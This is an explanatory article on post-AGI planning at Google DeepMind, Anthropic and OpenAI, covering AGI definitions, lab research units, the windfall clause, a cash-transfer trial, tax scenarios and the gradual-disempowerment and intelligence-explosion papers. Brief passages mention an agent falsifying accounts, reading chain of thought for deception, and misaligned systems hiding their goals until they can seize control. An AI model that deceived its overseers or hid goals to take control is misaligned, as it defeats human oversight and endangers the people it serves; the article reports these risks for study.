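# Planning for a world after AGI: what research teams at frontier AI labs are doing

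## What planning for a world after AGI means, and which labs do it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of mental tasks people can do. Post-AGI planning is research on how the economy, the state and the rest of society would work once such AI exists. Since 2025, a growing share of this research has come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all now employ people to work on it.

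This research is about what would happen if AGI were built. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) look at what follows human-level AI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". They also allow that AGI may prove a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. Much of the planning would then be unnecessary. They argue for planning anyway because nobody can rule out faster and larger change.

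Most safety research at the labs deals with nearer-term problems, namely alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend) and the misuse of present and next-generation systems. Post-AGI planners ask what problems would remain if alignment worked.

### Where the line for AGI lies

The labs do not agree on what AGI is, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, has put his name to two different definitions. In September 2026, he and two colleagues launched a publishing platform called the DeepMind Institute. Their launch essay reserves the term AGI for a system that can match the human brain in every cognitive ability, so a system that lacks even one does not qualify (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, uses a less demanding definition. It requires a system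 to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, which a system could do while still failing at some. The report's glossary calls this level "minimal" AGI.

OpenAI's website describes AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems", without specifying how many problems or whose level. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, works with colleagues on thresholds for AGI that depend on how far AI transforms the economy, regardless of its test scores. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may come as a society of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model, and may never take the form of a single mind.

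These differences matter when somebody announces that AGI is here. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra and said that it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Asked whether AGI had arrived, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think it might be about this model", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). Within two weeks Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. His answer follows from the stricter definition, because he and his co-directors hold that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. The case is closer by the median-person standard, but Genewein and colleagues still judged current models "not yet general enough", though superhuman in many respects.

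Genewein and colleagues don't insist on an exact threshold for AGI. They borrow a theoretical measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle generate, giving simpler tasks more weight. Intelligence is continuous on this scale, and AGI is a region of it. For their purposes, they need a clear distance between that region and the next one up.

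The next level up is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI more capable than large organisations of people across a very wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues' test is whether an AI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using only the technology of 2010. An ASI would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could first build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

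The range between AI as capable as the median person and AI as capable as a whole research field is wide, and a system that matched human experts at everything would fall somewhere within it. So "after AGI" is not a single condition that a government could prepare for once. Genewein and colleagues think the transition may be better described as a series of large changes than as a single step. A policy that suits a country with cheap median-level AI might be useless a few years later.

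### How close the labs think it is

Genewein and colleagues list three things AI systems have already done: produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Brockman thinks AGI may have arrived, while Legg and his co-directors, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, expect the remaining gaps "to be closed soon". Anthropic predicted in March 2026 that "far more dramatic progress" would follow within two years, and that extremely powerful AI would come far sooner than many people think.

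None of these statements forecasts a date for AGI under an agreed definition, and the technical report is more cautious than the executives. It puts AGI "perhaps within the next decade or less" but says it could take longer. A company that believes even the cautious estimate has a reason to spend money on the consequences now. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, and argues that the pace of progress may call for something bolder. The announcement set up a fund to hold 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval, and gave labour-market disruption as its example of what the money might address.

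Google's commitment also shows in how its senior people spend their time. 9to5Google (2026) reported that, under changes announced in August 2026, Hassabis would work with Google's chief executive on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise the people who run the lab's models.

### Who pays tax when agents do the work

Taxation is one example of how post-AGI planning differs from the research around it. If AI agents took over much of the paid work in a country that raised a large part of its revenue from wages, the country would need to work out who pays tax.

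A safety team would check whether an agent that keeps a company's books follows its instructions or falsifies figures to finish the job. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes this kind of work. Researchers train the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and harmless, and then test whether it stays honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances. Even if the agent passes every test, the books are accurate and the company pays all the tax it owes, the government may still collect less than before, because the company has stopped paying the clerks whose wages were taxed.

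Measurement teams study how AI is affecting the economy now. Anthropic's *Economics* page describes an index that tracks how people use AI tools around the world and in every sector of the economy. OpenAI's economists work on similar questions. *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI bring unemployment?"), an article by 杨 in the Chinese financial press, reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, spoke to central bankers at a forum in Portugal in mid-2026. He told them that the mass job losses many people feared had not happened, and that the number of software development jobs had not fallen as predicted. A finance ministry can use such measurements to see whether the change has begun, but not to work out how to raise money at a level of automation that no economy has yet reached.

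That is the post-AGI team's question, and answering it usually requires a model. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out three possible paths for the economy to 2030. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) falls from 60 to 45 percent.

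As a hypothetical example, a state might tax wages at 30 percent and income from capital at 15 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, it would collect $24 from every $100 of national income, including $18 from wages. If the labour share fell to 45 percent, it would collect $21.75, about a tenth less. The economy would have to be roughly 10 percent larger to make up the loss, which could happen quite quickly, since GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year in the extreme scenario.

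So total revenue may be the easier problem. In the same scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and many of them would need state support. The budget would also depend more on taxing capital, which can often move abroad more easily than workers can. The labour share could also fall below 45 percent. At 10 percent, the same invented tax rates would bring in $16.50 per $100, with only $3 of that coming from wages. A government would then have to rethink what it taxes, and perhaps who owns the capital.

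The extreme scenario is one end of a wide range. In the mildest of the three, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, which would barely affect public finances. Such a wide range makes policy harder to design. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies that governments could adopt. Their criteria include whether each policy would work across different scenarios, its feasibility, its effect on welfare, and how much agency and democratic power it leaves people with.

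### The units and the people in charge

Safety, measurement and planning involve different questions, but the labs' departments are not neatly divided along those lines. The Anthropic Institute does all three. Anthropic formed it from a team that stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, a team that studies how people use AI, and the economics team. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* dates the launch to 11 March 2026, and The Decoder put the initial staff at around 30. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it. The economist Anton Korinek joined on leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity, and Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anthropic gives the institute four subjects: jobs and the economy, threats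 and resilience, the behaviour of AI systems in the world, and AI that does AI research.

Google DeepMind has researchers working on post-AGI questions and a separate venue for essays about them. The research was under way by January 2026, when the lab advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London. Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) quoted the lab as calling the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions a post-AGI world would raise. Alex Imas is now Director of AGI Economics, and works with Legg and the economist Andrew Koh on how and when gains in AI capability transform an economy.

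The DeepMind Institute, launched on 16 September 2026, is a publishing venue, closer to a journal than a laboratory, and Legg is its managing editor. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that it aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public and is open to researchers both inside and outside Google. One of its first essays was on safety and discussed reading an AI's chain of thought for signs of deception.

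OpenAI's work is more scattered. Chatterji leads a team that studies how AI affects jobs, as described in *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, Head of Strategic Futures Dean Ball discusses how people can keep control of their institutions as AI grows more capable. OpenAI (2026) included "workforce and economic transition" in the public policy agenda it issued in June. On 20 August 2026, it also began *Intelligence Age*, a series of essays on the next economy. The company presents the series as a home for independent voices, but Asirvatham and Mokski, who wrote its essay *The future of the firm*, manage teams at OpenAI.

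The table gives the position in December 2026. Where it has "by", the unit existed at that date and may be older.

| Unit | Start | Head | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: post-AGI and AGI economics research | By January 2026 | Alex Imas (AGI economics) | How do gains in AI capability change the economy, and when? |
| DeepMind Institute | 16 September 2026 | Shane Legg, managing editor; Demis Hassabis and James Manyika are co-directors | What would AGI mean for humanity, and how should society respond? |
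| Anthropic Institute | 11 March 2026 | Jack Clark | How will powerful AI change jobs, security and society, and who should govern AI that improves itself? |
| OpenAI: economic research | By mid-2026 | Ronnie Chatterji | How does AI affect jobs? |
| OpenAI: Strategic Futures | By November 2026 | Dean Ball | How can people keep control of their institutions? |

Much of what these people publish carries a disclaimer. The DeepMind Institute calls its essays conversation starters and says they shouldn't be read as Google's official view. Korinek and colleagues, Ball, and Asirvatham and Mokski attach similar notes. A tax proposal in one of these texts is therefore an employee's argument, which the employer has not promised to support.

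The table has no rows for Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which also train large AI models. The announcements and news reports cited here don't describe a comparable unit at any of the three. This is weak evidence that no such unit exists, because none of these sources was based on a search for one.

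## First attempts inside the labs, up to 2024

The units in the table are recent, but people in and around OpenAI had been working on parts of the same problem since 2016. They drafted a contract for sharing AI profits and ran a large trial of cash payments. OpenAI also had a team to prepare for AGI, which it closed in October 2024.

### A promise to give away extreme profits

The windfall clause is a promise an AI company would make before it knows how much it will earn from AI. If its profits ever reached a sizeable fraction of the world's total output, the company would give away a rising share of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the details at the University of Oxford in *The Windfall Clause*. OpenAI helped fund the work, and Cullen O'Keefe listed an OpenAI email address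 as his contact.

The clause works like an income tax with brackets, except that the brackets are based on the company's annual profit as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Share given away | Company's profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
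|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar and has little reason to hold its profits down. The thresholds are so high that Apple, the second most profitable company of 2018, would have owed nothing on profits of about 0.06 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 percent bracket.

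*The Windfall Clause*, an earlier, shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), estimated the expected cost of signing for a company with a 1 percent chance of earning such profits by 2060. Discounted to the present, it was about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year. American law requires directors to act in their company's interests, and a promise this cheap could meet that requirement as ordinary corporate giving that earns goodwill.

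The clause is easiest to sign while hardly anyone expects a windfall. If the chance of one rose from 1 percent to 20 percent, the expected cost would rise to about $13 billion, and directors would find it much harder to justify.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They argue, however, that the clause needs the consent of only a few companies, while a large tax reform needs a political majority, and that the money could go to people in any country. Careful drafting could close some loopholes, but they concede that the clause alone probably can't stop a company determined to break its commitment.

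No major AI company had adopted the clause by the start of 2025. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved as "No".

The nearest thing to the clause was OpenAI's profit cap, which limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in. Investors who supplied $6.6 billion in late 2024 wanted the cap removed, and their money would have become debt if OpenAI had kept it, according to Ebrahim (2026). OpenAI restructured as a more conventional for-profit business in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the change. Nolan (2025) reported that its non-profit foundation committed $25 billion to health and to helping society withstand disruption from AI, including job losses. Anthropic's planned share fund is closer to a variant in the 2020 report, in which a company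 gives shares to a non-profit body. Neither commitment has the clause's main feature, a rate that rises as profits grow.

The clause also did not specify who should get the money. A later project, the Windfall Trust, would hold the money for all humanity and pay it out as a basic income, starting with the poorest people, according to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*.

### A thousand dollars a month for three years

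A basic income is a regular payment with no conditions attached. In Y Combinator's *Basic Income* (2016), Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, offered to fund a study of one. He expected some version of it to become national policy "as technology continues to eliminate traditional jobs", and thought there was too little data on how it would work. That May, *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016) named Elizabeth Rhodes as research director and announced a pilot in Oakland.

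The full trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. The organisation behind it, OpenResearch, is independent of Altman and OpenAI, though together they contributed more than $24 million, The 19th (2024) reported. The Decoder put Altman's share at $14 million.

Two non-profit organisations, one in Texas and one in Illinois, paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty level. The average household income was $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

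*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups using surveys, state employment records and time diaries on a phone app. People who received $1,000 worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, and their participation in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. They earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. In the paper's January 2026 revision, the gap in participation was 4.1 points, the gap in income was $1,800 a year, and the gap in hours was one to two a week. Both groups worked more by the end of the trial than at the start, but the control group's hours rose further.

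Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and they reported feeling better in the first year, but that effect then disappeared. These results are averages, and the effects may differ by age. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* reports that people in their 20s spent most of the time they took off work on education, and that the trial detected no effect on employment among people aged 30 to 40.

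Recipients spent $310 a month more than the control group, including $67 more on food, $52 on rent and $50 on transport, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024). Their support for other people, such as gifts and loans to relatives, rose by $22, the largest increase relative to what the control group spent. The $310 is much less than the extra $950 a month they received, partly because people under-report what they spend. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for this, and its estimates imply that recipients spent between 56 and 74 cents of each extra dollar. Much of the rest made up for lower earnings. The effect on recipients' net worth was close to zero.

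This is good evidence on how low-income Americans respond to extra money while jobs are available, and it counts against the fear that they would stop working. It is much weaker evidence about the future Altman had in mind. The recipients chose to work a little less, but people whose jobs had disappeared would have no such choice, and $12,000 a year would have to replace their wages instead of adding to them. Recipients also knew that the payments would end, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs.

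With a thousand recipients spread over 19 counties, the trial was also too small to affect prices. If everyone received the money, landlords might raise rents and absorb part of it. Because donors paid, the trial did not test how a government would fund such payments while its wage-tax revenue was shrinking.

More trials of this kind would leave the same gaps. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people. All of them took place in an economy that still depended on human work.

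### OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, had commented on drafts of the windfall clause report. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. Futurism's *The world is also not ready* takes its title from this warning. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He added that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time was a different question, but he thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working in AI policy for the rest of his career. According to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, he left OpenAI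 because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported that the team's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, then OpenAI's new chief economist, and that the other members joined various teams. Chatterji still leads the economic work. A colleague of Brundage's who had done less conventional policy research, on digital sentience and the governance of AI agents, resigned soon after the team was split up, telling staff that there no longer seemed to be a place at the company for that kind of research.

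Some of the projects went to a team called Mission Alignment, according to *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. Altman had announced a month earlier that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Data Phoenix described the team's task as explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and checking that the company's operations were consistent with the aim of AGI that benefits everyone.

Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role studying how the world would change. In July he announced he was leaving too, and OpenAI did not say who would replace him or whether the post would continue, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO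 refresh* (2026) reported that the heads of safety systems and of ethics had also left by mid-August, during a wider change of leadership ahead of an expected stock market listing.

Within 21 months, OpenAI closed two teams that worked on preparing for AGI and lost both of their leaders. Slow social change is hard to study when teams close that quickly, since the payments in the cash trial alone took three years. OpenAI still works on the subject. It published proposals for the economy in 2026, and Dean Ball now writes about some of the same questions.

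### Korinek's eight challenges

Meanwhile, academic economists were asking how AGI would affect the whole economy. Korinek (2024) set out the problems in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, a paper for a conference of the International Monetary Fund and the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank. He joined Anthropic in 2026.

Korinek starts from a standard equation for the modern economy, Y = A F(K, L), in which output (Y) depends on technology (A), capital such as factories (K) and labour (L). Capital is easy to add and labour is not, so workers are scarce and wages have risen with output. He assumes that AGI arrives and that robots soon match people at physical work. The equation then becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is AI computing power and robots. The plus sign means that a machine can replace a worker completely. An employer would then have no reason to pay a worker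 more than the price of a machine that does the same job, and that price falls as machines multiply.

How far wages fall depends on whether machines can eventually do all work. In one scenario that Korinek developed with Donghyun Suh, AI automates all work within 20 years. Economic growth settles at 18 percent a year, while wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In another, some tasks always remain for people, growth stays at about 2 percent and wages keep rising. Even if such tasks remain, a burst of automation could push wages down for a time. The model assumes either that such tasks will remain or that they won't, so its results aren't evidence for either outcome.

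Taking AGI as given, Korinek lists eight challenges for policy:

1. Income distribution. Pensions and unemployment benefits usually depend on having worked, so societies would need ways to distribute income that don't, such as a basic income.
2. Education. Many skills would lose their market value, though people would still need education to take part in public life.
3. Social and political stability. Widespread job losses could cause unrest and weaken democratic institutions.
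4. Macroeconomic policy. Governments would have to tax something other than labour, and central banks could no longer rely on unemployment as a guide to inflation.
5. Competition. The cost of computing power and talent favours a few large AI companies, which might extend their power across most of the economy.
6. Intellectual property. The law would have to settle who owns what AI invents, and for how long.
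7. The environment. Very fast growth could greatly increase energy use and emissions, although AI might also speed up the development of cleaner energy.
8. Global governance. Every country would benefit from safe AGI but only a few actors would bear the cost of making it safe, so countries would need to share that cost.

The windfall clause and the cash trial both deal mainly with the first challenge. Korinek thinks a "small sliver" of the extra output could, in principle, compensate the workers who lose out, but he expects the politics to be difficult, above all between countries. A government can tax the winners and pay the losers at home, but no institution does this on a large scale across borders, and poorer countries that depend on cheap labour could lose the most.

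## The argument in 2025 that safe AI would not be enough

Korinek asked what would happen to wages if machines could do people's work. In early 2025, two papers from outside the frontier labs examined what else people would lose. Both argue that things could go badly wrong even if every AI system did what its developers and users intended. If that is right, solving alignment would leave other problems that need their own research.

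### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions can't run without human labour and thought, so they have a reason to keep people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labour and thought.

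Farmers, drivers and baristas help provide a cup of coffee because they want wages, and the customer can afford it because someone pays the customer to work too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Companies would still have strong reasons to adopt AI. They can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and income taxes add to the cost of human labour, and AI has few equivalent costs. Expectations alone could speed up the change. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they will stop investing in the skills for it, and people will become less able to compete with AI.

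States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this dependence to public schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. With AI, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits and automate much of its police force and army. Oil states are the nearest real example, because their governments need little from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a state needs little from its citizens, if they are in place first.

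The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep spreading such an idea without human believers. The paper's early example is Sydney, an erratic persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and is far from an example of a culture that no longer needs people.

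Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but lose their say in how the economy and the state develop. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### How a loss in one institution weakens the others

A government could respond to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a basic income, one of the options Korinek considered. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would ease the economic problem but make a political one worse. Citizens would depend on the state for income instead of funding it, so they would have little to withhold if it ignored them.

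Companies can also use economic power to change the rules. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the more people they replaced, the more money they would have to do it.

People could lose influence over their country even if every AI system did what its users asked. In a hypothetical country, companies let AI choose their suppliers and staff because it chooses better than their managers did. The finance ministry comes to rely on taxes from those companies, and has AI draft its laws because that is faster. Voters get their news from AI assistants they like and trust. After some years, very few important decisions depend on what voters want.

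Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting such a drift by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Their possible remedies include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, heavier taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the profit it costs. They say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees, and adds that the problem would remain even if the world survived the other dangers from AI.

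### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening, competition would put those who refused to go along with it at a disadvantage. A company that kept human managers could lose customers to one that didn't, and a cautious country could fall behind a less cautious one.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this too simple. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that the paper includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. Societies have often fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. He expects political movements and open conflict over AI, and thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before it exists.

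Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and other countermeasures, so Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance or the competitive pressure would be. They describe a way people could lose influence, and give little basis for judging how likely it is.

Another possible protection is ownership, since people who can't sell their labour could live on shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, a co-author, made the same comparison in an interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, and added that kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads. Both examples fit relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because figureheads can live very well.

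The small share of extra output that Korinek describes could also keep everyone comfortable, but only if those in control chose to share it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme case in which they would not. He argues that owners of capital have always needed workers, and that AI and robots would end that dependence, leaving the elite with no incentive to support a basic income.

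Carvalho worries mainly about the small group of people who would control the AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that control could pass to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Competition policy, which Carvalho favours, could break up a group of owners, but it would do little if every competitor had handed its decisions to AI.

### A century of change in ten years

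Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI improved slowly. The other paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), is about what would happen if AI improved very fast. Forethought, a research organisation, published it in March. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, in which either misaligned AI takes over or aligned AI solves every other problem.

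"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a world in which everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arrived in ten years. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People and institutions can't speed up tenfold, so a fairer comparison might be a century in which technology advanced at its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

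The argument that this could really happen uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Research effort has grown by roughly 4 percent a year, which implies that technology improves by about 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25, percent a year.

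For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort would have to rise about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent a year, a roughly 600-fold increase over a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse project from trends in computing power and algorithms that, once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would grow about ten-million-fold in a decade, even on conservative assumptions. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratory work and physical experiments, and still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

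The conclusion depends heavily on how much research has to wait for experiments. In a footnote, they try a different equation, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do because some experiments must be done in sequence. The same ten-million-fold increase still raises the rate of progress thirteenfold, from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, but this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". Their projection also assumes that governments and companies don't agree to slow down.

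### What can wait for aligned superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the main decisions of such a decade "grand challenges". A development qualifies only if its handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The table lists eight, with the main reason not to leave each to a future AI.

| Grand challenge | Example | Why some work can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems hide their goals until they can seize control | The danger comes early |
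| Destructive technologies | Engineered diseases, or swarms of insect-sized armed drones | The danger comes early |
| Concentration of power | A ruler has an automated army that never refuses an order | The danger comes early, and so does the best chance to act |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI argues persuasively for false claims | The danger comes early |
| Permanent values | A regime keeps copying the same loyal AI officials | The best chance to act comes early |
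| AI agents and digital minds | A law decides whether AI systems can own property | The best chance to act comes early |
| Space | One country takes most of the solar system's resources | The best chance to act comes early |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety grow faster than the rest | The best chance to act comes early |

The other two are the chance of shared abundance, which societies could miss, and developments nobody has thought of yet. Gradual disempowerment is grouped under competitive pressure.

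Some work can wait until AI can help with it. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see little use in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology. Their test for whether to work on a problem now is whether it will arrive before AI can help, or whether the best opportunity to deal with it will have passed by then.

A coup is one problem that could arrive before superintelligence can help solve it. Somebody might seize a government with the help of AI well short of superintelligence. That person would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

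Opportunities can pass for several reasons. Early rules tend to last. The main treaty on outer space, for example, has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties also take years to negotiate, even with good advice. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. They could agree in advance to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.

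By this test, part of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. An aligned superintelligence could probably design a better tax on AI companies than any economist today. But a government would still have to adopt it, and voters are best placed to insist on that while the state needs their work and taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the rules that protect voters' influence need to be in place before that need ends, as Norway's were before it found oil.

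### How this work differs from safety research

The two papers ask for a different kind of research from most of what safety teams do.

| | Near-term safety research | Post-AGI planning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | An AI system may misbehave, or people may misuse it | AGI arrives, and problems remain even if it behaves as intended |
| Object of study | A model or agent and its safeguards | Economies, states and cultures that contain many AI systems |
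| Time horizon | Present and next-generation systems | The years and decades after AGI, whenever it comes |
| Method | Training, testing and attempts to break the model | Economic models, scenarios, history and policy comparison |
| Evidence | Test results that other researchers can try to repeat | Historical parallels, early trends and results that depend on assumptions |
| Sign of failure | The system lies, ignores instructions or helps an attacker | People lose income or influence while the systems work as intended |
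| Who can act | Mainly the lab that trains the model | Mainly governments, courts, employers and voters |

The last row matters for the labs because they can't change a country's tax law by retraining a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that no single AI system or event causes gradual loss of control, so managing it would depend in large part on how societies integrate AI and meet people's needs.

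The planners cannot test their predictions as safety teams can, and this is a serious weakness. A safety team that thinks a model will deceive its users can put the model in a situation where it might and observe what it does, but nobody can run a country without human labour for ten years to find out whether its elections still matter.

Some work serves both safety and planning. The Frontier Red Team, the stress-testing team within the Anthropic Institute, uses the methods of safety research. If it found that a model could break into hospital computers, the lab would have to decide whether and how to release the model. To plan their defenses, hospitals would need to know how long they had before other companies' models could do the same. The same test helps to answer both questions, which is a good reason to put the team in the institute, although the test itself is not a study of life after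 AGI.

Decisions about how a model should behave also belong to both kinds of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its instructions are to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. A lab would train the model to follow its answer, as it would with any other rule about behaviour. The purpose would be to stop one person from gaining too much power, which would be easier to do with an AI that always obeyed its user. The two kinds of research can conflict here, because a perfectly obedient automated army would meet the goal of controlling AI but would be disastrous for democracy.

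### The case that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this planning starts from a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They argue that each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden improvement in models doesn't change the economy equally fast.

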